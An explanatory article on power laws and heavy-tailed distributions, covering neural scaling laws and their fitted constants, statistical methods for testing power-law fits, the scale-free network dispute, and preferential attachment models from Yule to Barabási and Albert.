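# Power laws and heavy tails in AI scaling and event statistics, and the processes that can produce them

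## What power laws and heavy tails are, and where AI shows them

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For example, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational pull between them to a quarter, because the force varies as the distance to the power −2. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies a quantity instead of adding to it, every power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

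AI has at least two well-measured examples of power laws. The average error of a language model (a program trained to predict text) falls roughly as a power of the resources used to train it. Word frequencies in its training text also approximately follow a power law, with a few extremely common words and a vast number of rare ones.

### Curves and distributions

Those two examples share a name and a formula but are different kinds of thing. A power-law curve relates two measured quantities, such as a model's error and the computation used to train it. A power-law distribution describes how often each value of a single quantity occurs.

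Cities show both a power-law distribution and a power-law curve, as Altmann (2024) points out in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*. In 1913 the physicist Felix Auerbach ranked German cities by population and noticed that the r-th largest had about 1/r the population of the largest. Dresden, in sixth place, had 1/6.22 the population of Berlin. This pattern is a distribution because it involves only one measured quantity, population. The curve relates economic output to population. In American cities, output grows roughly as population to the power 1.12, so a city twice the size produces about 2.17 times as much. Neither exponent can be inferred from the other.

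A neural scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a network's error to its resources. Quantities such as downloads per published model, dollars lost per incident and occurrences per word have distributions. Only distributions can have heavy tails or infinite averages, so it makes no sense to ask whether a scaling law has them.

### The tail exponent

For a power-law distribution, the chance that an item exceeds size x is

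P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a)

where m is the smallest size at which the law holds and a is the tail exponent. A smaller a means a heavier tail. Few real distributions obey the formula all the way down, so people usually speak of a power-law tail.

The same distribution can be reported with three different exponents. The share of items of size x or larger is (x/m)^(−a), which falls as x^(−a). Differentiating this formula gives the density, the relative frequency of sizes close to x, which falls as x^(−(a+1)). If the r-th largest of n items has size x, then about r/n of the items are at least that large, so r/n ≈ (x/m)^(−a). Solving for x gives x ≈ m(n/r)^(1/a), so size falls with rank as r^(−1/a).

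Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Zipf, is the best-known power law for ranked data. The frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/r, so the rank exponent is 1, the tail exponent is 1 and the density exponent is 2. Newman's standard review, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, gives density exponents, which are 1 larger than a. Its value for the words of *Moby Dick* is 2.20, so a = 1.20 and the rank exponent is 0.83, close to Zipf's 1.

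Text for training language models has a similar distribution. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) counted tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) in a large educational web corpus and got a standard Zipf plot. Pairs of adjacent tokens followed a broken power law, one whose slope changes partway. Roughly three quarters of the corpus's about 130 million distinct pairs occurred five times or fewer.

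### When the mean and the variance are infinite

The range of a power-law distribution that starts at size 1 can be divided into bands of 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on. Each band holds 10^a times fewer items than the one below it, but the items are ten times larger, so each band adds 10^(1−a) times as much to the mean as the one below it.

With a = 1.5, successive tenfold bands of size add 2.05, 0.65, 0.21 and so on to the mean, for a total of 3. With a = 1, every band adds 2.3, so the sum grows without limit. With a = 0.8, each band adds 1.6 times as much as the last. The mean is therefore infinite whenever a is 1 or less. The variance depends on the squares of the sizes, which grow a hundredfold per band, so its threshold is 2 instead of 1. A distribution with a = 1.5, for example, has a finite mean but an infinite variance.

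Any real sample still has a finite average, but Newman explains that this average is no guide to the next sample, because it depends on the few largest items and those keep growing. The largest of n items grows roughly as n^(1/a). His data on 119 wars from 1816 to 1980 give a = 0.80, with intensity measured as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries involved. At that exponent, a record ten times as long should contain a worst war about 18 times as intense. The worst war in the data, between Paraguay and Bolivia, reached 382, so the worst in the longer record would reach about 6,800. In a record ten times longer again, the formula gives more deaths than there are people. The power law must therefore stop holding above some size, called a cutoff. The cutoff makes the true mean finite, though it can still be far above any estimate based on the record.

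Five of the twelve exponents in Newman's collection lie in the range where the mean exists but the variance doesn't. Expressed as a, they include 1.22 for telephone calls received, 1.30 for the populations of US cities and 1.40 for visits to websites. The value for citations of scientific papers is 2.04, just above 2, the threshold beyond which the variance is finite.

### How different this is from a normal distribution

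Adult heights cluster around a typical value, and the normal distribution, or bell curve, describes them well. The tallest adult on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. The table compares five distributions with the same median, the value that half of all items exceed, and shows the chance that an item is ten or a hundred times the median.

| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 10 times the median | Chance of exceeding 100 times the median |
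|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation half the median | about 1 in 10^72 | less than 1 in 10^8,500 |
| Exponential | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 10^30 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 1 in 63 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Power law, a = 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |

An item ten times the typical size practically never occurs under a normal distribution, but under a power law with a = 1, one item in twenty is at least that large. Each tenfold increase in size reduces the share of items above that size by the same factor, 10^a, which is why people also call power laws scale-free.

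The exponential row marks the boundary for heavy tails, which fall more slowly than any exponential, so very large values are never negligible. Power-law distributions have heavy tails, and so do some others.

### The rivals

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity is normally distributed, is the most troublesome. Suppose the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2. Then the chance of exceeding 10 times the median is 12.5%, for 100 times it is 1.07%, and for 1,000 times it is 0.028%. Between 10 and 100 times the median, the tail falls like a power law with a = 1.1, and between 100 and 1,000 times, it falls like one with a = 1.6. The line bends gently on logarithmic axes, and nobody would see the bend in data covering only a factor of ten or so.

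Which distribution is right matters a great deal. This lognormal has a finite variance and a mean about 7.4 times its median. A power law with a = 1 would fit the middle of the same data tolerably, but it has no finite mean.

The stretched exponential, whose tail falls as exp(−c·x^b) with b between 0 and 1, is also heavy-tailed but eventually falls faster than any power law. A power law with an exponential cutoff follows a power law up to some size and then falls quickly. Its tail isn't heavy, though it behaves like a heavy tail over most of the observed range. Newman gives a likely example of each distribution: sightings of North American bird species for the lognormal, the number of entries in people's email address books for the stretched exponential, and the areas of forest fires for the power law with a cutoff.

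### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is how many there are. D is the number of tokens in the training text. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates about six operations per parameter per token: two to run the model forward and four for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. So C ≈ 6ND.

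Loss is the average error of the model's predictions. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The average of these penalties is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. Guessing evenly among the 50,257 tokens that Kaplan's models could choose from would give a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 13.5%.

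No model can reach zero, because text is not fully predictable: after "she opened the", several words are reasonable. The irreducible loss is the floor that the fitted loss approaches as resources grow without limit, and the rest is the reducible loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, combined these pieces in the formula that most later work uses:

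L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well trained. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Fitting the formula to data determines all five constants.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula and obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these values give a parameter term of 0.081 and a token term of 0.075, for a total loss of 1.97. More than nine tenths of that loss is the floor, E, which scaling does not reduce. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, a hundredfold increase in compute, would lower the total only to 1.89, but it would cut the reducible part by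 more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069.

### How researchers measured the curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu made the first broad survey of how error changes with the amount of training data, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of each data set that doubled in size, using roughly 50 years of processor time. Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four fields. The measured exponents usually lay between 0.07 and 0.35, below the 0.5 or 1 that existing theory mostly predicted. Better network designs lowered the error curve but did not make it steeper. The team also expected the power law to stop holding at both extremes, with networks doing little better than guessing when data are scarce and error levelling off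 when data are plentiful.

Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, focused on language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their data sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When nothing else limited performance, loss fell as a power law, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Their formulas allowed loss to approach zero, although they noted that the curves must flatten eventually. They concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models and only a little into more data.

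Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed with that advice. From more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced the disagreement largely to Kaplan's small models and to leaving the parameters that encode the vocabulary out of the parameter count.

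Refits have since produced different exponents, which the table lists beside the originals. They include two from *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), on newer collections of runs called Farseer and SK-Grid. In every row except Kaplan's, the compute exponent is αβ/(α+β), the rate at which the reducible loss falls as compute grows, when developers divide that compute optimally between parameters and tokens.

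| Fit | α (parameters) | β (tokens) | Compute exponent | Floor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.050 | none |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, Hoffmann's runs | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 1.82 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, Hoffmann's runs | 0.347 | 0.367 | 0.178 | 1.82 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
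| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 1.75 |

Recent fits of this formula put α and β between about 0.24 and 0.37. Kaplan's exponents are far smaller, but much of the gap comes from leaving out the floor, E. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Pythia family of language models with and without E, leaving it out cut the exponent nearly in half.

On logarithmic axes, the curve of total loss against compute flattens at larger scales because the irreducible loss, E, stays constant. With Besiroglu's constants, a tenfold increase in both parameters and tokens, from 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, lowers the predicted loss from 3.44 to 2.53. A straight line through those two points has a slope of 0.067 in compute, close to Kaplan's 0.050. The same tenfold increases from Chinchilla's size give a slope of 0.010, although the reducible loss (total loss minus E) shrinks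 by the same factor of about 2.3 in both cases. Only the reducible loss follows a straight line on these axes, and plotting it requires knowing E.

The hard part is estimating E, the loss floor. When Videau and colleagues let parameters and tokens interact in the formula, the fit improved and the estimated floor for the Farseer runs fell from 0.45 to 0.03. None of their runs was large enough to show where the loss levels off. Mlodozeniec and Frei found in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) that versions of the same formula that fit the existing runs equally well can give estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differ by a factor of 14 to 146.

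### What the shape might reveal

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list neural scaling laws alongside Kepler's and Boyle's laws as simple empirical laws, and name predicting the scaling laws as an open problem. Altmann is warier of the comparison with Kepler, because the laws he studies are entirely statistical and researchers have disputed their meaning for decades. Newman reports the conventional view that many mechanisms produce power-law distributions, and that the mechanism varies from case to case.

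Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks on artificial sequences that contained no power law, and the loss still fell as a power law. So although text follows Zipf's law, that may not be why the loss curves of language models follow a power law. What, if anything, can we infer about a process from the shape of the curve or distribution it produces?

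## How to test whether data follow a power law

Researchers have to establish that data follow a power law before they can infer a process from it. Since Vilfredo Pareto studied the distribution of wealth in the late nineteenth century, they have usually plotted a histogram on logarithmic axes, looked for a straight line and measured its slope by least-squares regression. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) showed that this method can give badly wrong results. They proposed instead to choose the size above which the power law might hold, estimate the exponent, test the fit by simulation, and compare it with rival distributions. Their procedure is for distributions and doesn't address the loss floor, which is the problem in fitting curves such as neural scaling laws.

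### Why a regression line misleads

Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers from a power-law distribution with a = 1.5 and a smallest value of 1, then estimated the exponent by regression. An ordinary histogram gave a = 0.39, and one with bins that widened in proportion to size gave 0.19. Both values imply an infinite mean, though the true mean was 3. The standard errors were 0.05 and 0.02, so both estimates were more than 20 standard errors below the true exponent.

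The far tail causes much of the trouble, because most equal-width bins there hold one item or none. Empty bins drop out because zero has no logarithm. Bins with one item all have the same height, which flattens the fitted line. Regression gives each one-item bin as much weight as the first bin, which holds over a thousand items.

Plotting the share of items above each size avoids the empty bins, and regression on that plot gave 1.48 or 1.49. But the usual error formula greatly understates the uncertainty, because it assumes independent points and neighbouring points here are calculated from mostly the same items.

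A high r², the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, is weak evidence of a power law, because lognormal data can also produce a high r². Clauset and colleagues plotted samples of 100 numbers from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, all starting at 15, and all three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes.

### Estimating the exponent and the lower bound

Suppose the power law holds above size m. The density at x is then (a/m)(x/m)^(−(a+1)). Multiplying the densities of all n observations gives the likelihood, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of a that makes it largest. The logarithm of the likelihood is

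n ln a − n ln m − (a+1) Σ ln(xᵢ/m)

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/m)

with a standard error of about a/√n.

For example, if m = 10 and the five losses are 12, 15, 20, 40 and 100, their ratios to m are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10. The logarithms of these ratios add up to 4.97, so a = 5/4.97 = 1.01. The standard error is 0.45, which is too large to tell whether the mean is finite. With 500 losses and the same average logarithm, the standard error would be 0.045. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations as a rule of thumb.

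For counts, such as deaths or downloads, replace​ment of m with m − ½ in the formula gives an estimate accurate to about 1% when m is 6 or more. Treating counts as continuous can cause a large error when m is small. On whole-number data with a = 1.5 and m = 1, the uncorrected formula estimated a as 3.46. Virkar and Clauset (2012) adapted the whole procedure for data that exist only as totals per size band, though banding loses information and makes the tail harder to judge.

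All this assumes m is known. If m is too low, the fit includes data that don't follow the power law, which biases the exponent. If m is too high, the fit discards data that do follow it. Clauset and colleagues therefore try many values of m. For each one, they fit the exponent a to the data above it, then find the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative shares, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. They keep the m with the smallest distance.

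In their trials, this worked well with about 1,000 or more observations above m. Many real data sets have fewer. For example, from a data set of 9,101 terrorist attacks, the method kept the 547 with at least 12 deaths, and the uncertainty on that count was 1,663.

### Testing the fit and its rivals

The formula returns an exponent for any data, even data that don't follow a power law. To test the fit, Clauset and colleagues generate many artificial data sets. They draw sizes below m from the real data and the rest from the fitted power law, in the same proportions as in the original. They then fit a new power law to each artificial set and measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the set and its fit. The p-value is the share of artificial sets that fit worse than the real data do. If it is 0.1 or less, they reject the power law. Estimating p to within about 0.01 takes some 2,500 artificial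 sets.

A high p-value is weak evidence for a power law when data are scarce. In tests with fewer than about 100 observations, lognormal and even exponential data usually passed as power laws.

The last step compares the power law with alternative distributions. For each alternative, Clauset and colleagues calculate the likelihood of the data under the power law and under the alternative, then take the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. A positive result favours the power law, but only if it is large compared with its expected random variation.

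This comparison can be uninformative, as it is for the five losses. They are only 1.1 times as probable under the best-fitting power law as under the best-fitting exponential. Yet the chance that a loss above 10 also exceeds 1,000 is about 1 in 100 under the power law and about 1 in 5 quadrillion under the exponential.

### How 24 data sets fared

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that researchers had suspected of following power laws. Seventeen passed the simulation test. The table shows nine of the 24, with exponents converted to a.

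| Data set | Observations in the tail | a | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in *Moby Dick* | 2,958 | 0.95 | 0.49 | good support |
| Wars, 1816–1980 | 70 | 0.7 | 0.20 | plausible, but so are rivals |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 547 | 1.4 | 0.68 | plausible, but so are rivals |
| Populations of US cities | 580 | 1.37 | 0.76 | plausible, but so are rivals |
| Citations of papers | 3,455 | 2.16 | 0.20 | plausible, but so are rivals |
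| Telephone calls received | 102,592 | 1.09 | 0.63 | better with a cutoff |
| Solar flares | 1,711 | 0.79 | 1.00 | better with a cutoff |
| Californian earthquakes | 11,697 | 0.64 | 0.00 | rejected; better with a cutoff |
| Wealth of the richest Americans | 302 | 1.3 | 0.00 | rejected |

The simulation test can only reject a power law; it can't show that no other distribution fits better. The solar flare data, for example, had a p-value of 1, the highest possible, yet the comparison with other distributions clearly favoured a power law with a cutoff.

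The tests ruled out the exponential for all but three data sets, but ruled out the lognormal only for the sizes of web downloads. The team considered only word frequencies truly convincing as a power law, and even there the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive (p = 0.69).

Careful fitting also changed some of the exponents. The exponent for *Moby Dick* fell from Newman's earlier value of 1.20 to 0.95, which is too low for a finite mean. For wars, the estimate is 0.7 with a standard error of 0.2, but a lognormal, which always has a finite mean, fits about as well.

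### The dispute over scale-free networks

The biggest dispute the procedure caused was in network science. A network is scale-free if its nodes' degrees, meaning the number of links each node has, follow a power law. For two decades many researchers believed that most real networks, from the web to protein interactions, were scale-free.

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 network data sets. Many contained several degree distributions, since a directed network, for example, has separate counts of incoming and outgoing links. Only 29% of the data sets had a plausible power law in at least half of their distributions. When they also required at least 50 nodes in the tail, an exponent a between 1 and 2, and no other distribution that fit better, the share fell to 10%. Only 4% of the data sets met these standards for nearly all their distributions.

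Broido and Clauset found that the lognormal beat the power law in 48% of comparisons and lost in 12%, with the rest inconclusive. The lognormal did better even though the comparisons slightly favored the power law, because they used only the part of the tail where the power law fitted best.

Some of their choices worked against the power law. Networks of fungi and slime moulds, which grow across a surface and were unlikely candidates, made up 28% of the collection, and none qualified. Leaving them out raises the 29% to 40%, though the strictest category only grows from 4% to 5%. The comparison also favoured a power law with a cutoff in 56% of cases. Any finite network must have a cutoff, because a node can't have more links than there are other nodes. However, dropping that alternative from the comparison changed the overall results little.

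Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* reported that network scientists mostly accepted the statistics but disagreed about what they meant. In *Steak-pun networks* (2018), the network scientist Petter Holme described one camp that treats being scale-free as a statistical property of the data and another that treats it as something that emerges from how a network forms.

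Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2019), in *Scale-free networks well done*, argued that Broido and Clauset had looked for unrealistically pure power laws. Even preferential attachment, the best-known model of scale-free networks, doesn't produce a pure power law. In this model, new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. In its simplest version, the share of nodes with d incoming links is 4/((d+1)(d+2)(d+3)), which approaches 4/d³ for large d. The share is only 58% of 4/d³ at d = 10, and 94% at d = 100.

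Voitalov and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, long established in statistics:

P(X > x) = ℓ(x)·x^(−a)

Here ℓ(x) is any function that varies slowly at large sizes, such as a constant or a logarithm. They estimated the exponent a of each distribution's tail with three methods that converge on the right value for any distribution of this kind. They classed a distribution as a power law if all three estimates were below 4, a limit they call arbitrary. Of 35 undirected networks, 49% qualified. Of 49 directed networks, 24% qualified for both incoming and outgoing links, and 82% for at least one.

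The broader definition allows any shape below some size, and that size can be larger than anything in the data. Voitalov and colleagues accept that no test on a finite sample can therefore confirm or reject it. Their 49% is the share of networks for which all three estimates of a were below a limit, but those estimates can still differ. All three were about 1.1 for the internet's main routing network, but they were 1.98, 1.23 and 0.99 for the social network Hyves, which also qualified. For collaborations between actors, which did not qualify, they were 2.7, about 6,700 and 1.4.

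Data from distributions other than a power law can also pass the test. One of the three methods, the Hill estimator, applies the maximum-likelihood formula above to the largest observations. For a lognormal as wide as the one in the previous section, it would give a value far below 4.

Artico, Smolyarenko and colleagues (2020), in *How rare are power-law networks really?*, took an intermediate approach. They tested whether the tails matched a flexible version of preferential attachment, accounted for the dependence among degrees within a network, and required an 80% chance of detecting a departure of a chosen size from the model. Almost 65% of the networks they tested passed. But they acknowledge that many other models would fit finite networks equally well.

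The three percentages contradict one another less than the papers' titles suggest, because they come from different collections of networks and use different definitions. Heavy-tailed degree distributions are common, but there is rarely good evidence that they follow a power law rather than a lognormal, and neither reply to Broido and Clauset provides much.

### Curves need a floor

A loss curve is a set of measurements at chosen model sizes, so counting rare events in a tail isn't the difficulty. Regression is a reasonable tool here, provided that the formula includes the irreducible loss, E. If L = E + A/N^α, the slope on logarithmic axes is

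−α·(L − E)/L

Fitting a straight line to the total loss therefore gives the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. When half the loss is reducible, the fitted exponent is half the true one.

This is why the exponent for the Pythia models nearly halved when Barkeshli and colleagues left out E. The omission also made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times larger.

Subtracting an estimate of E and fitting a straight line to the remainder works only if the estimate is extremely accurate. In the earlier example based on the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in compute cut Chinchilla's reducible loss from 0.157 to 0.069, a compute exponent of 0.18. Setting E 0.05 too low, an error of less than 3%, changes the exponent to 0.12, while setting it 0.05 too high changes the exponent to 0.38. Researchers therefore need to fit E together with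 the other constants.

Besiroglu and colleagues obtained those constants when they checked Hoffmann's work by recovering 245 of the training runs from a published chart and refitting the same formula. They found that Hoffmann's constants fitted the recovered data poorly and had implausibly narrow error margins. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500.

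The original constants also conflicted with the paper's main advice, based on two other methods, to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. In this formula, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power β/(α+β). Hoffmann's exponents give 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens, so a thousandfold increase in compute would mean about 24 times the parameters and 43 times the tokens. The refitted exponents give 0.51 and 0.49, which is close to the recommended equal growth.

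Barkeshli and colleagues used the recovered runs to test the formula itself. They excluded the five runs with the highest losses, fitted 80% of the rest and predicted the remaining 20%, repeating this for 20 random splits. A small neural network and kernel regression, another flexible method, each had a little over half the formula's prediction error.

Fitting a separate curve of loss against tokens for each model size, with its own floor and exponent, gave about a sixth of the two-variable formula's error. A closer fit is expected, because the separate curves have many more adjustable constants. But their exponents mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, while the formula assumes a single value of 0.37, which is a reason to treat the formula as an approximation. This variation hardly matters for dividing compute between parameters and tokens, since the neural network gave exponents of 0.48 and 0.50.

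These problems are hard for a paper's readers to spot. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling. Forty-five of them described their trends with a power law, but most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. The survey proposes a checklist of what to report.

### What a good fit establishes

A good fit describes the data usefully over the range it covers, and often that is enough. Clauset and colleagues give the example of network engineers planning for rare overloads, who may need to know only that the tail is heavy, not which formula describes it.

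Even within that range, the constants in a scaling law depend on choices made in fitting it. Barkeshli and colleagues found that changing which runs they included shifted their constants in nearly all cases, and their stated error margins leave out this uncertainty. The loss at each model size also depends on how well the training was tuned. Small models can often represent a better solution than training finds, so perfect tuning at every size might in principle remove the power law in model size.

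Power laws are also tested less thoroughly against alternatives for curves than for distributions. Barkeshli and colleagues compared their power-law fits with an exponential approach to a floor, which usually fitted at least five times worse. But among distributions, the exponential was easier to rule out than the lognormal. The power law's advantage over the exponential was also about as large for artificial random sequences as for real text.

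A good fit to a power law also doesn't show what process produced the data. Broido and Clauset disagree with Voitalov and colleagues on most other points, but both groups hold that a degree distribution alone can't show how a network formed, because very different processes can produce the same distribution.

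## Preferential attachment

Preferential attachment is growth in which an item gains in proportion to what it already has. A paper with 100 citations gains new ones ten times as fast as a paper with 10. Altmann notes that the idea is so closely tied to power laws that researchers often treat a scale-free network as evidence for it. Researchers have discovered it several times, and Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Re-inventing Willis* traces it from a 1920s model of biological genera, through word counts and citations, to the web.

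### Yule's genera

In 1922 John Willis and Udny Yule found that the number of species per genus follows a power law. To explain this, Yule supposed that each species produces new species in its own genus at rate s, and that each genus produces new genera at rate g.

The number of genera then grows as e^(gt), so most genera are young, and the share older than t is e^(−gt). Ignoring chance, a genus of age t contains e^(st) species. It has more than x species if it is older than ln(x)/s, so

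P(X > x) = e^(−g·ln(x)/s) = x^(−g/s)

and the tail exponent a is g/s.

Suppose the number of species in a genus doubles every million years and the number of genera doubles every two million. A genus with 4 species is two million years old, and half of all genera are at least that old. A genus with 16 species is four million years old, and a quarter are at least that old. Each fourfold increase in size halves the share of genera that are at least that large, so a = 0.5, roughly the value that fits Willis's data.

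Yule also solved the model exactly, with chance included, and got the same tail exponent. In the exact solution, the sizes of genera of the same age follow a geometric distribution (the whole-number version of the exponential), which has no heavy tail. The heavy tail appears only when genera of all ages are counted together, and the largest genera are mostly the oldest.

### Simon's words

The economist Herbert Simon applied the same idea to word frequencies in 1955. In his model, each word added to a text has probability p of being one that has not appeared before. Otherwise it repeats an earlier word, with a chance proportional to how often that word has already occurred. This amounts to copying the word at a random earlier position.

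When the text is N words long, a word with K occurrences gains (1−p)K/N more, on average, for each word added. A word that first appeared at position N₀ therefore occurs about (N/N₀)^(1−p) times. First appearances are spread evenly through the text, so the share of distinct words that occur more than x times is x^(−1/(1−p)), and

a = 1/(1−p)

With p = 0.1, a is 1.11. In a text of 100,000 words, a word that first appeared at position 100 would occur about 500 times, and one that first appeared at position 10,000 would occur about 8 times. In the exact solution, the share of distinct words that occur only once is 1/(2−p), or 53%.

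As p approaches zero, a approaches 1, the value in Zipf's law. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot disputed Simon's explanation. The model also can't produce a value of a below 1 while p stays constant, and the careful estimate for *Moby Dick* was 0.95. Simon covered this case with a version in which new words become rarer as the text gets longer. If p falls as N^(−0.05), a is 0.95.

### Price's citations

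Unlike a new word, which has already been used once, a new paper has no citations, so it would never get any if papers gained citations strictly in proportion to those they already had. Price solved this in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) by counting publication as the first citation.

He illustrated the process with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Each time a player draws red, which counts as a success, the player returns the ball and adds another red one. The game ends when the player draws black. The chance of at least n successes is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1), a power law with a = 1.

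More generally, suppose a paper with k citations attracts new ones in proportion to k + h, where h is a head start that every paper gets, and suppose each new paper cites c earlier ones. Then k + h grows as the number of papers to the power c/(c+h), and by the same argument as for words,

a = 1 + h/c

Price chose h = 1. In a data set of 783,339 papers with 6,716,198 citations, c is 8.6, so his rule gives a = 1.12. The estimate for citations in the previous section was 2.16, which would require a head start of about ten citations.

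### Barabási and Albert's networks

Barabási and Albert made the idea famous in 1999 with *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*. In their model, a new node joins the network at each step and links to m existing nodes, each chosen with probability proportional to its degree.

After t steps the network has mt links and so 2mt link ends. A node of degree k gains an average of m × k/(2mt), or k/(2t), links in the next step. A node that joined at step t₀ therefore has a degree of about m(t/t₀)^(1/2). Its degree exceeds x if it joined before step t(m/x)², so the share of such nodes is (m/x)², and a = 2 for any m. This is Simon's model with p = 1/2, because one end of every link is attached to the new node and the other to an existing node.

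Barabási and Albert also removed each ingredient in turn. Without the preference for well-connected nodes, the degree distribution was exponential. Without new nodes, a power law appeared at first, but eventually every node was connected to every other.

Their measured exponents did not all match the model. Converted to a, they were 1.1 for the web, 1.3 for film actors who had appeared together, 2 for citations and about 3 for a power grid. Simon's older model fits the web better. *World-Wide Web scaling exponent from Simon's 1955 model* took p from data on the web's growth and obtained a = 1.1, which corresponds to a p of about 0.09.

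Vazquez (2026) points out in *Local network growth* that picking a node at random and linking to one of its neighbours is enough to produce preferential attachment, so nobody needs to know which nodes are popular. A node with ten links is a neighbour of ten others, so this rule selects it roughly ten times as often as a node with one link. A researcher who finds a paper and then cites something from its reference list follows a rule of this kind. This kind of rule also produces clusters of mutually linked nodes, which are common in real networks but nearly absent from large networks grown by the basic model.

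### Stronger and weaker attachment

The power law depends on attachment being proportional to size. In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz worked out what happens when the chance that a node with k links gains another is proportional to k^q instead of k. The table gives the results of their formulas for a network of a million nodes in which each new node makes one link.

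| Attachment exponent q | Degree distribution | Links of the best-connected node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no preference) | exponential | about 20 |
| 0.5 | stretched exponential | about 50 |
| 1 (proportional) | power law, a = 2 | about 1,400 |
| 1.5 | one dominant node | nearly 1 million |

The tail is a stretched exponential when q is below 1. When q is above 1, one node eventually links to nearly all the others. When q is above 2, there is a nonzero chance that every newcomer links to the first node, and at q = 3 that chance is 27%.

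In practice, these cases are hard to tell apart. Krapivsky and colleagues found that for q between about 0.8 and 1, the distributions hardly differ for nodes with up to 1,000 links. The most cited paper in the data set above had 8,904 citations, which they judged consistent with either q of about 0.86, which gives a stretched exponential, or a power law whose a is about 1.5. Networks with q slightly above 1 can also follow a power law for a very long time before one node dominates. A power law in the data therefore doesn't establish that attachment is proportional, even if preferential attachment did produce it.

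### The age objection

In Barabási and Albert's model, a node's age largely determines how many links it has. A node that joined when the network was 1% of its present size should have about ten times as many links as a newcomer. Adamic and Huberman (2000), in *Power-Law Distribution of the World Wide Web*, checked this against registration dates for 120,000 websites. Links to sites followed a power law with a = 0.94, but the correlation between a site's age and its number of links was only 0.03. If 120,000 nodes joined at a steady pace and followed the model's formula exactly, the correlation would be about 0.4.

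Their explanation was that sites differ in quality, so an exciting site from 1999 will soon overtake a bland one from 1993. They still thought that a site probably gains links in proportion to the number it already has, but at a rate that differs from site to site. They preferred a model in which each site's number of links grows by a random fraction at every step, which is a form of multiplicative random growth.

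Barabási, Albert and two colleagues replied in the same journal that Adamic and Huberman should have averaged over sites of the same age. They had no access to the web data, so they used data on 392,340 film actors. A plot of individual actors showed no more of a pattern than the plot of websites, but the average number of connections grew as career length to the power 0.49, close to the predicted 0.5.

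Averaging resolves only part of the objection. The basic model also implies that items of the same age should be similar in size, as Yule's exact solution shows for genera. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (Golosovsky, 2018) reviews measurements on Wikipedia and citation networks in which the sizes of same-age items vary much more, with distributions closer to a power law or a lognormal. Some papers go almost uncited for years before their citations accelerate.

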